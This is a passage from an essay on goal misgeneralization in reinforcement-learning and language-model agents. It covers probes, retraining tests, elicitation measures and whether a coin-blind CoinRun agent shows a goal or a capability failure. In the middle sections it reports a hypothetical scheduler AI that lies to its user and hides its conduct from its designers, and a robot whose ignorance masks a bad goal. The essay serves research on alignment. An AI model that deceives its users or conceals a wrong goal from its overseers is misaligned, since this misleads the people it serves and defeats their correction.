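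- If the same probe does nearly as well on an untrained network of the same design, its success reflects the input and the probe's own abilities, not what the agent learned.
- If it succeeds on a sibling network that does fetch moved coins and fails on the agent under investigation, the probe is evidently good enough, and its failure on the agent means much more.
- If small probes succeed as well as large ones, the information is probably in a form that later layers can easily use.

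Even then, only an edit that changes the agent's behaviour shows that the agent uses what the probe has read.

### A language model's map of its grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to test whether an agent that takes a wrong turn is pursuing the wrong goal or is mistaken about where things are. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. It saw an entire grid of walls and open squares, given as text, and chose one move at a time to reach a goal square.

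Probes were trained to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason about its move. On 11×11 grids, a probe with an extra nonlinear layer correctly identified 75.7% of squares, while a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, correctly identified 39.1%. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model represented very little of the grid.

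On its map, the probe usually marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and was poor at identifying walls. Its best guess was still less than two squares from the goal on average, even in 15×15 grids. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations by then were mostly about the next move.

Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the probe's map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. They take this to mean that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to aim for the goal. Such an agent resembles the blindfolded person who wants the coin but does not know where it is.

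The inference is plausible, but the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves are equally good whenever the goal lies diagonally, so a move that is wrong in the real grid will often be right on a slightly inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map at every grid size. Among moves that were wrong on the map, 61% to 87% were right in the real grid, depending on its size. At least some of the time, the model evidently had better information than the probe could extract.

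The match was closer when they let the map contain several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. They took this as a sign that the model acts under uncertainty about these positions. But each extra position makes more moves acceptable, so the match would have improved to some extent whatever the model was doing.

Another set of probes was trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. A two-layer probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe might do this by computing the route itself from any map encoded in the activations. To check, Arghal and colleagues varied the probe's size. A four-layer probe did no better overall than the two-layer one, which they take as evidence that the probes were decoding plans already in the activations. That is reasonable, although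 a larger probe can also do worse because it memorizes its training examples, and there were only 3,000.

When they tried to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations, the results were less clear. They made pairs of grids with the agent or the goal in different places, chosen so that no best move in one grid was a best move in the other. They then copied activations from one grid into the model's processing of the other. Copying them one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the points in the text where the probes had found the map. Copying them in all layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the grid itself or just before the answer. Replacing the grid's activations in every layer is much like showing the model another grid, so we learn little from this about where the model stores its map.

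In another 144 attempts, the two grids called for the same move, and copying activations never changed the model's choice, so the edits were not simply disrupting the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many layers, which makes it easy to read from one layer but hard to change there. The maze agent's direction, by contrast, could depend on one activation out of 32,768, so testers have to edit much more of some networks than others before a null result is informative.

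## Testing how quickly the agent can be retrained to the intended goal

Retraining an agent is a less precise test than editing its activations, but it doesn't require knowing where the network encodes the target. The capability condition of Shah and colleagues is also based on retraining, since it compares tuning a model with learning from scratch. They mention tuning a model by rewording its prompt or by training it further on a small amount of data. Anyone running the test has to work out the details.

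### Setting up the test

Like the training data for a probe, the tuning data have to separate the target from the proxy, and even data that look new can allow a shortcut. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote a program for counting one letter in a string directly into the weights of a small network, then trained the network further to count a different letter. In some of the tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number. A network can get all of those strings right by counting the old letter and adding that number, but it will fail on strings without this pattern. The tester therefore has to score the tuned agent on new levels where no such shortcut works.

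The pass mark must be higher than an agent that ignores the coin can score. A policy that only moves right gets more than half of the coins in the levels that Armstrong and colleagues used, so passing at 60% would prove very little. The tester can train a sibling network on moved coins to find an achievable score, then set the pass mark a little below it.

The tester also decides which weights may change. If only the last layer can change, the agent can use only the features its earlier layers already detect, as in the experiments on retraining classifiers. If all the weights can change, the agent can also learn to detect new features. All the weights must be trainable in the network that learns from scratch, because its random early layers detect few useful features.

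The tester then counts how many levels each network needs to reach the pass mark, and compares them:

savings ratio = 1 − (examples needed in tuning / examples needed from scratch)

A ratio near 1 means the agent needed almost no tuning. A ratio of 0 means its earlier training did not help, and a negative ratio means that training slowed its retraining. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that a new network would need 100,000 levels with moved coins.

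| Agent before tuning | Levels needed | Savings ratio | Savings compared with an agent known to be coin-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the coin but ignores it | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Detects coins only beside a wall | 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Coin-blind | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0 |

The coin-blind agent needs half as much training as a new network, even though it has never detected a coin, because it can already run, jump and dodge. The ordinary savings ratio therefore reflects these skills as well as the ability the tester wants to measure. The last column removes their effect by replacing the new network with an agent trained on levels with an invisible coin. That agent plays well but cannot have learned what coins look like.

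The row for the coin-blind agent applies only if its network could learn to detect coins. If it could not, neither tuning nor training from scratch would reach the pass mark, and the ratio would be undefined.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A high ratio does not show that the agent could detect coins before tuning. The tuning levels contain coins mid-level, so an agent could learn to detect them during tuning. If coin detectors are easy to learn, the coin-blind agent might also need only 1,000 levels, and the test would not distinguish it from an agent that already detected coins.

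A low ratio can mislead too. Shah and colleagues describe a continually learning agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. They count this as goal misgeneralization. The long delay may reflect a lack of useful data more than a lack of capability for sustainable chopping, because an agent can learn very little in a world without trees.

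The strongest evidence that quick tuning can reveal an existing ability comes from networks whose abilities the researchers already knew. When Jain and colleagues trained such networks on a new task, the networks often seemed to lose an old ability, but the training had mostly added a thin "wrapper" on top of it. A few steps of training on the old task brought the old behaviour back, as did removing a few weights or neurons, and a linear probe could still read the old answers from the activations. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, though the researchers found similar results in language models trained on simple stories. These results do not show that an ability a network lacks always takes long to learn.

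A tester can also look for the intended behaviour before any tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call training *elicitation* if it makes a language model more likely to do things it could already do in practice, and *creation* if it brings new behaviour within reach. They point out that a large gain in performance is compatible with either. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for straying from its original behaviour, the odds of one response against another change as follows:

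log(odds after) = log(odds before) + (difference in reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right response once in 1,000 tries, so the logarithm of the odds is −6.9, and the right response earns 1 more than the wrong one. With β = 0.2, training raises the logarithm of the odds to −1.9, and the model gives the right response 13% of the time. With β = 0.1, it rises to 3.1, and the model gives the right response 96% of the time. The score rises sharply, but training has only amplified something the model already did occasionally. Li and Liu therefore mainly check whether the untuned model produces the behaviour when it gets many tries.

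For CoinRun, this would mean running the agent many times on the same level and counting how often it turns back for the coin. But an agent that chooses its moves partly at random will sometimes bump into a coin it cannot detect, so the count is evidence of detection only if it falls when the coin is invisible. The formula also treats each input separately. Training could make the agent more likely to take a route that happens to reach the coin on each tuning level, without giving it any way to find the coin on a new one.

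### How quick is quick

Savings ratios vary continuously, and nothing about the agent with a ratio of 0.80 settles whether it was tuned "quickly". This is one reason to take seriously Shah and colleagues' description of their definition as provisional. A tester can avoid choosing a threshold to suit the result by fixing it in advance, but another tester could reasonably choose a different one.

For large language models, the comparison with learning from scratch is a very weak test of whether the model already had an ability. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns, and when an expression had none, the model still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" One more example in the prompt might correct this, whereas training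 such a model from scratch would take vastly more data. But almost any task that a language model can learn with some further training, including one it could not do at all before, also takes far less data than training from scratch, so nearly all such tasks would count as abilities it already had.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's activations while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This distinction doesn't depend on retraining speed, but it is strict. An agent with a good coin detector that needs fifty levels of training to start using it would count as lacking the ability to fetch moved coins, unless somebody found the right activations to change.

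Another possible measure is the number of weights a tester has to train. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A hundred parameters cannot store much, so most of what the tuned model needed was presumably already in the original. A savings ratio therefore means little unless the tester also reports which weights were trainable, since a model that looks incapable with ten trainable weights can look capable with ten thousand.

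Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its tuning data, in bits. They record the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example. A loss of 0 means that the model was certain of the right answer, and a loss of 1 bit means that it was guessing between two equally likely answers. Then:

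excess description length = (sum of these losses) − (number of examples × the final model's average loss on new examples)

If the labels are random, the model guesses from start to finish, so the difference is about zero however long it trains. Otherwise, the difference measures how much the model has learned that helps it with new examples.

Suppose that a tester tunes two agents on pictures from CoinRun, each labelled with an expert's choice between going on and turning back. Both agents start by guessing. One works out the rule after 2 examples and the other after 500, and neither makes a mistake after that. With these invented figures, the excess description length per example would be:

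| Number of tuning examples | Agent that needs 2 examples | Agent that needs 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The agent that needs 500 examples has learned nothing of use after 100, so the amount it has learned per example starts at zero, rises, and falls only once it has learned the rule. Donoway and colleagues report a similar difference in language models. When tuning brings out an ability the model already has, the amount learned per example falls steadily as the data increase. When tuning teaches a new ability, the amount may rise at first. They could also switch a task from the second pattern to the first by teaching the model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, which cut the amount of information the task needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the two patterns reflect what the model could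 do before tuning.

Judging by the shape of the curve is less arbitrary than using a threshold, but still somewhat arbitrary. A tester who began with 500 examples would see both curves fall and miss the difference. A model may also improve quickly at first just by learning the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves. They found that existing and new abilities also differed when they tuned only a small set of weights. This began to do worse than tuning all the weights at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for existing abilities and at more than 1 bit for new ones, but they cannot yet explain these values. Their measure also depends on the training algorithm, and they have worked it out only for training on labelled examples, not for reinforcement learning.

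### An agent that worked out the coin without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues retrained a CoinRun agent without giving it any reward information from the levels with moved coins. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), had five steps:

1. The agent trained as usual, on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saved the pictures from its first 50 steps.
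3. The algorithm compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen function as the reward.

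Another version, called "prudent," skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates. Both versions got more of the randomly placed coins than the standard agent.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent also turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent jumped against the end wall forever. In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents' goals, because monsters beyond the coin don't matter to an agent that finishes when it touches the coin. The standard agent's apparent lack of skill may have resulted from where it was heading.

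The extra 100,000 steps are one two-thousandth of the original 200 million. That would give a savings ratio of 0.9995, but the comparison is not fair because nobody measured how long a new network would take to reach 71.70% on levels with moved coins. An agent that misses more than a quarter of the coins also might not meet a sensible threshold for success. Still, the speed suggests that the agent either could already detect coins in some way or could learn to very quickly.

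We don't yet know which of these is right. The person's choice between two candidates supplied only one bit of information, so everything else the agent learned about coins came from the original training or the new levels. The original levels never showed a coin away from the end. The 50 new levels could, and such pictures can teach a network to distinguish coins from walls even without rewards. Training "without new reward information" can therefore still provide new information about the target. A tester could learn more by building the candidate reward functions from the original pictures alone and checking whether either follows a moved coin, but the algorithm is proprietary, so this check is hard for outsiders to run.

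### Supplying what the agent may be missing

Some tests need no retraining, so they cannot teach the agent the very thing that they are supposed to find. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on language models that also process images, starts from a list of the abilities that a task depends on. The tester supplies the results of those earlier steps correctly, supplies them incorrectly, or leaves the model to work them out, and compares its performance in the three cases:

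capability in state a = P(the model succeeds, given that the tester sets the prerequisites to a)

If a language model often fails to reach a goal square in a grid, telling it where the goal is can help show why. If it then does well, it had trouble locating the goal rather than pursuing it. If it does no better, either it isn't trying to reach the goal or it can't plan a route. Giving it a false position helps to decide between these, because a model that moves competently to that position can plan a route and is trying to reach the place it was told is the goal.

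Errors that consistently go in one direction are another clue. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model grids in which it had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. A model that navigates badly should have no such preference. The 75% would be more convincing if compared with how often random wrong moves would go towards the key.

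### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses in pursuit of a goal. They define

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model can therefore be fully goal-directed at a task that it does badly, if it does as well as its abilities allow.

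In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked a model to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement. To test its measuring skill, they first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated towers built by a model that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. With three blocks, choosing two at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, and the best choice gives 16.25 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 16 cm and its towers average 15.5 cm (invented figures), its goal-directedness is (15.5 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 0.5.

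Of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in early 2025, most were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower. Context length did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its ability.

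The method would measure the difference between an agent that cannot detect coins and one that can but ignores them, though it requires measuring each ability separately. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on the whole task, and that it understands how the subtasks fit together. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score could come from a general lack of effort or from another goal learned in training, such as keeping answers short.

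### Handing a model the criterion it failed

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models were unable to do something or did not prefer to do it. It scored 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations with a user in a crisis involving suicide or self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's messages, and revised and weighted a list of criteria for a good reply, such as directing the user to a suitable crisis service. The models often recognised the crisis but left out something the clinicians had asked for.

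To find out why, they took failed criteria from 120 of the conversations and showed each model two replies in random order: its own, and a clinician's reply that met the criterion. They asked the model which was the better message to send, without mentioning the criterion. Separately, they gave it the criterion word for word and asked which reply met it. They then worked out how much of the lost score went with each pattern of answers:

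| Which reply the model thinks is better | Can it identify the reply that meets the criterion? | Share of the lost score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Yes | 85.0% |
| Its own | No | 4.1% |
| The clinician's | Yes | About 11% |

Most of the loss therefore came from criteria that the models could apply but tended not to follow. Rein and colleagues also checked that the models were competent judges by asking them to tell a deliberately weak reply from a clinician's. They excluded Llama 4 Maverick, which succeeded only 66% of the time. Swapping the order of the replies changed about 6% of the verdicts.

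The 4.1% probably underestimates missing ability, because recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. In another experiment, Rein and colleagues took cases where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and had named what its own lacked. When they gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write a new reply, it met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. A model given the criterion also knows what to look for, which it did not know when it wrote the original reply.

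The 85.0%, on the other hand, may overstate how much the models disagree with the criteria, because part of their objection was to the clinicians' replies themselves. They preferred the alternative reply 34.0% of the time when it came from another model, compared with 10.4% when it came from a clinician. They also tended to prefer longer replies, although they still chose their own in 92.8% of pairs of similar length. Rein and colleagues do not claim to know why a model left something out of its original reply, or whether the model or the clinician was right. In many cases the models argued that the omission was correct, which is a disagreement about the goal rather than a failure to understand it.

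A CoinRun agent's only output is its next move. It cannot read a criterion, answer a question or carry out a subtask on request, so a tester who wants to know whether it could have fetched the coin has to retrain it or look inside its network.

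## Goal failure, capability failure or both: deciding when the representation is missing

Suppose probes that locate the coin in a sibling network fail on this agent, and the agent needs as much extra training as one that has only encountered invisible coins. The sensible conclusion is that the agent does not represent the coin. People who accept this can still disagree about whether it failed in its capabilities, its goal, both or neither.

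### The case for a capability failure

The coin-blind agent couldn't detect the coin, so no change of goal would have got it to the coin, and it seems wrong to blame its goal. Shah and colleagues agree, and say that their capability condition more precisely picks out the situations that concern them.

*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* describes a hypothetical AI scheduler that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. After the pandemic starts, she asks for a video call. The scheduler knows she prefers this, but it presses her to go to a restaurant and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The paper suggests that the worst failures will come from models like this one, which "know" that their designers would object and hide what they are doing. An agent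 that has no representation of what its designers want cannot set out to hide that it is doing something else.

An obvious objection to calling this a capability failure is that the coin-blind agent has not lost any ability, since it could not detect coins in training either. In the usual examples the agent does lose one, as when Langosco and colleagues' agent can no longer play after the contrast of its picture changes. Shah and colleagues describe capability failures as cases where the model "breaks" or "acts randomly", and the coin-blind agent does neither.

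The coin-blind agent fails their definition of goal misgeneralization, but it meets all three criteria they used to choose examples: the model behaves badly in the new setting, visibly keeps clear capabilities there, and scores almost as well as possible on some non-trivial task. Langosco and colleagues would also have classified its behavior as goal misgeneralization, since they counted any run that missed the coin and reached the end.

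Those who call this a capability failure can reply that an ability can fail to carry over to a new setting without being lost, because Shah and colleagues treat capabilities as relative to the setting.

This is consistent, but it depends on calling the ability "fetching the coin", after the designers' goal, when "reaching the end" would fit the training levels just as well. A stopped clock that is right at noon and wrong at one couldn't tell the time at noon either, so it would be odd to say that its ability to tell the time had failed to generalize. So "the agent lacked a capability" is a better description than "its capability misgeneralized".

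*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post about AI systems that turn out unfriendly, raises the practical worry that people who hear about such failures tend to dismiss them as a "skill issue" that will go away as AI improves. Its example is an AI that seems in training to care about making people happy. A more capable version would probably work out what people mean by happiness, but this would not make it pursue happiness in that sense. Similarly, an agent that learns to detect coins may still run to the end of the level.

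### The case for a goal failure

The coin-blind agent's behaviour is coherent, competent and directed at the wrong place, which fits most definitions of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition concerns whether the agent can represent the intended objective.

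Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in all the training conditions. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a very different one, a training method that may produce any policy that is best in training may produce an agent that pursues the different objective in new conditions. The usual CoinRun levels are ambiguous between "touch the coin" and "reach the end". If the network cannot represent the coin, this outcome is certain, because any policy it learns that scores well must rely on something other than the coin.

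On this view, the agent only has to be able to represent the goal it pursues, so the intended goal need not exist anywhere but in the designer's mind.

The potential for harm is also much the same. In the experiment with the coloured spheres, the agent that followed a bad guide ended up with a large negative reward, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have got 0 or 1. Suppose that the agent had been unable to register its penalties. It would have followed the guide just as closely and lost just as many points. Its skill at following did the damage. (The equivalence has a limit, because an agent that knows what people want can also work around them, as the scheduler did.)

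One objection to this position is mainly about the word "misgeneralization". According to *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, which uses human evolution as its example, a system that never had a concept has no concept to misgeneralize. Steven Byrnes replied that "generalization" can neutrally describe the fact that training updates an agent in some situations and the agent then acts in others. The "mis" expresses the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says that the software did the wrong thing. Another commenter argued that it is the system's behavioural goal that misgeneralizes, meaning the goal one can ascribe to it to predict what it does. Someone else proposed "malgeneralization", to avoid implying that there is one naturally correct way to generalize, but worried that it would sound like "malicious". Byrnes's reading seems good enough, and it makes the term fit the coin-blind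 agent.

A more substantial objection is that the goal verdict puts an agent that cannot detect the coin together with one that detects it and runs past, although we should expect different things from them:

- Moving the coin never changes the route of the blind agent. It may change the route of an agent that detects coins, as moving the cheese did for Mini and colleagues' maze agent.
- Retraining only the last layer can get an agent that detects coins to fetch them, but there is nothing in the blind agent for a new last layer to use.
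- An agent that detects coins might later start to seek or avoid them after being trained on something else. The blind agent would first have to learn to detect them.

People who call this a goal failure can answer that we can name a failure before we explain it, just as doctors call a high temperature a fever before they know which infection caused it. This is a good answer as long as someone then looks for the cause. But the term "goal misgeneralization" often suggests a cause, since many readers will assume that the agent could detect the coin but had not learned to pursue it.

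### Both, or neither

We can also say that the agent could still get past obstacles but could not detect coins, and that it used the ability it had to pursue the wrong goal. These claims are consistent because a capability is always a capability for some task.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) discusses the skin-cancer classifier that learned to predict, competently, that lesions with rulers beside them are malignant. As a result, it fails to predict malignancy in more varied pictures. Hadshar concludes that in real-world settings a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

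*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a case where one repair reduces both goal and capability failures. Its agents propose their own targets and plan how to reach them, and a component called an estimator evaluates the targets and can reject bad ones. If the estimator is wrong about which targets are feasible, the agent can pursue a bad one, which looks like a goal failure. But judging feasibility requires the agent to understand what it can do and how it would reach the target, so the estimator can only be right in new conditions if a capability generalizes. Similarly, an agent would need a coin detector both to choose the coin as its target and to steer towards it.

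Answering "both" risks making the distinction useless. Every agent that misses its target fails at some task, so every goal failure would also count as a capability failure. Researchers can avoid this by specifying which capability is missing and testing for it separately.

Part of this is checking that the agents are still competent, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues did before counting their agents' low scores as goal misgeneralization. They measured scores on levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, and proxy performance on levels where the two differ. The proxy in the keys-and-chests task was hard to define, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. No more than three chests are within reach in the levels that separate the goals, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably giving too much priority to keys. The counts followed the same pattern as the scores, which suggests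 that the mice could still collect keys.

A coin-blind agent would pass checks like these, so its failure would count as a goal failure. A probe with the right controls would then show that it also lacks a coin detector. Both findings are true, so "both" is an informative answer for this agent.

The argument for "neither" is that a missing representation is a separate kind of failure. The best-developed version of this argument is the approximate alignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe, but it fits the flight-booking program better than the coin-blind agent, whose proxy does not approximate the intended goal.

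A more radical version draws on Friedl and colleagues, whose theory of honest AI assumes that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world itself. They leave open what happens when it doesn't, and ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. One could argue similarly that an agent with no concept of a coin can't be wrong about coins or indifferent to them, so it makes no sense to ask how its pursuit of the coin went wrong.

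This seems to be the weakest position, at least for CoinRun. The designers still have an agent that runs to the wrong place, and calling the failure "neither" doesn't help them predict what the agent will do or fix it. Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't need the assumption, because it refers only to policies and objectives.

### Giving the agent the missing representation

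One way to choose among these verdicts is to imagine giving the agent the missing representation and changing nothing else. If the agent would then fetch the coin, the missing representation explains the failure. If it would still run to the end, adding the representation would not have been enough to fix the failure.

This is easiest to apply to a planning agent with separate parts, such as the PlaNet agent that Ngo and colleagues describe. Suppose the agent's estimate of the current state leaves out the coin.

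- If the designers wrote its reward model by hand, so that it gives a reward for touching the coin, the agent is like the blindfolded person. Put the coin back into the estimate and the agent will go to it.
- If the reward model learned from estimates without coins, it learned that the reward comes at the right-hand end. Putting the coin back into the estimate changes nothing until the agent trains further.

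Both agents are coin-blind, but the first has a capability failure and the second also has the wrong goal.

The CoinRun agent is harder to test because it is a single network with no obvious place to add a representation of the coin. An added internal state would have no effect unless it were connected to the rest of the network, but a connection that steers the agent to the coin would amount to writing the intended goal in by hand. The tester needs a connection that lets the representation affect behavior without determining in advance whether the agent pursues the coin.

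The tester could train a new agent on the original levels, with the coin always at the end, and give it an extra input, such as an arrow pointing to the coin. This would make the coin easier to detect without changing the rewards or the levels. The tester would then move the coins and see whether the agent follows the arrow or goes to the end.

The result would depend on how prominent the arrow is. The classifier with two features illustrates this. Its proxy had size 3 and its target size 1, and each weight grew in proportion to the size of its feature. If the target has size a instead, the weights after some training are 3k and ak. When the two features conflict, the score in favour of the proxy is

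3k × 3 − ak × a = (9 − a²)k

| Size of the target feature | Score in favour of the proxy when they conflict | The classifier follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8k | The proxy |
| 2 | 5k | The proxy |
| 3 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | −7k | The target |

So a tester could get either answer by choosing a faint or a glaring arrow. A fairer test would make the signal about as strong as those that networks of this design develop by themselves, for instance by copying the coin detector from a sibling network that fetches moved coins.

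The maze agent and the bird classifiers represented their targets and still did not reliably pursue them. So with a perfect proxy in training, a coin detector would probably not have been enough to make the CoinRun agent fetch moved coins. This suggests that the agent's inability to detect coins was not its only problem.

Suppose we give the flight-booking program a fourth input, the number of daytime legs in each trip, when it books for the user who wants as few daytime flights as possible. The program looks for weights that reproduce the user's two past choices. Its old weights with a zero added, [1, -5, 2, 0], still reproduce both, so it keeps them and books exactly the same trips as before.

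Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the verdict still changes from capability failure to goal failure. After the addition, the program is capable of the intended goal, because somebody could set the weights to [0, 0, 0, -1] and it would serve this user perfectly. The program made the same bookings for the same reason in both cases, so the change is awkward if the verdict is supposed to describe what the program did, but less awkward if it is supposed to indicate how easily somebody could fix the program, since changing four numbers is now enough.

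Giving a system a missing representation can also make its behaviour worse. Hubinger and colleagues call a system *suboptimality aligned* if it behaves well only because of some mistake or limitation. They imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The robot cleans the room well, but it will stop if it learns what really happens to the dirt. Teaching a system to perceive more is therefore not always a safe repair, because a gap in its knowledge may be hiding a bad goal.

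### Matching the repair to the cause

The repair can also indicate the type of failure. It is natural to say that the agent lacked a capability if it needs a better camera, and that it had the wrong goal if it only needs to use what it already has differently.

If the input lacks the target, the agent needs a better sensor, such as a camera with a wider view or a memory for coins that have left the picture. More training can't help without one. The network must also learn to use the new input, by training on levels where the coin and the end of the level are in different places. Otherwise it can do as well as before by ignoring the sensor.

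**If the network could not encode the target, the agent needs a larger network or a different design.** For the flight-booking program, one more number is enough. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, a larger network is more likely to develop an internal search, which could then serve some other wrong objective. And if the coin is always at the end of the training levels, training does not favor tracking the coin over heading for the end, even with a larger network or a better sensor.

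**If training did not teach the target, the agent needs more varied training.** This worked for CoinRun and for the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25, so that it experienced periods without monsters, it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

It is hard to know in advance what to vary, because many things stay the same throughout training without anybody noticing. The designers of the scheduler, for example, would have had to think of a pandemic.

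Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when they disagree. This could help with a missing representation only if at least one of the models has learned to track the target. If every CoinRun agent in a group has learned only to run right, they will all run past the coin without disagreeing, so they won't defer to a person.

If the agent encodes the target but does not act on it, developers can reweight its existing features. Retraining the last layer does this for classifiers, and setting one direction channel to zero did something similar for the maze agent.

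Some other proposals apply only when the agent can represent the intended goal. Shah and colleagues suggest looking inside a model for signs that it "knows" its actions are unwanted, or using other models to expose those actions. One option is debate, in which two models earn rewards for pointing out flaws in each other's actions. Another is a second model that shares the first one's weights or activations, which might reveal what the first one knows. An agent that cannot represent the coin has no such knowledge to reveal, so these methods would find nothing wrong with it.

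Repairs to the sensor or the network support a diagnosis of capability failure, and reweighting supports one of goal failure. More varied training doesn't separate the two. For example, a level with the coin in the middle teaches the network both what a coin looks like and that coins, rather than ends of levels, bring reward. A designer who succeeds with this repair doesn't learn which of these the agent needed. Under the repair test, the failure of an agent that never learned to detect the target therefore counts as both a capability failure and a goal failure.

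### When more skill makes things worse

Whether a failure is labeled a goal failure or a capability failure matters most when the wrong label leads to the wrong repair. The main argument for this uses Ngo and colleagues' example of a planning agent, which better predictions can make worse if its reward model is wrong. They conclude that measures that normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

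The following invented figures show the effect. Suppose that the coin is always off the direct route to the end of the level. The agent's plan works out with probability q. When it doesn't, the agent wanders about and hits the coin 30% of the time. An agent with the right reward model gets the coin whenever its plan works, and also sometimes when it fails:

chance of getting the coin = q + 0.3(1 − q)

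An agent that plans to reach the end gets the coin only by accident, when its plan fails:

chance of getting the coin = 0.3(1 − q)

| Chance that the plan works | Agent that plans to get the coin | Agent that plans to reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15% |
| 70% | 79% | 9% |
| 90% | 93% | 3% |

Better planning helps the first agent but hurts the second. Hadshar cites a similar result from a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues. Among agents trained on a faulty reward, the more capable ones departed further from the intended goal, sometimes quite suddenly. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but in both cases more skill makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

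The coin-blind agent belongs in the right-hand column. If its designers call this a capability failure and respond with more training on the same levels, they will get an agent that runs to the end more reliably and still misses the coin. General improvements would affect it the same way they would affect an agent that detects the coin and ignores it. Only teaching it to detect the coin might have a different effect, and evidence from other networks suggests that this would not fix the failure by itself.

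The effect is smaller in CoinRun than in the invented figures. Most randomly placed coins there lie on or near the path to the end of the level, so an agent that survives longer also touches more of them by chance. Its score could then rise even though it is no closer to the intended goal.

### Whether the agent's real goal matters

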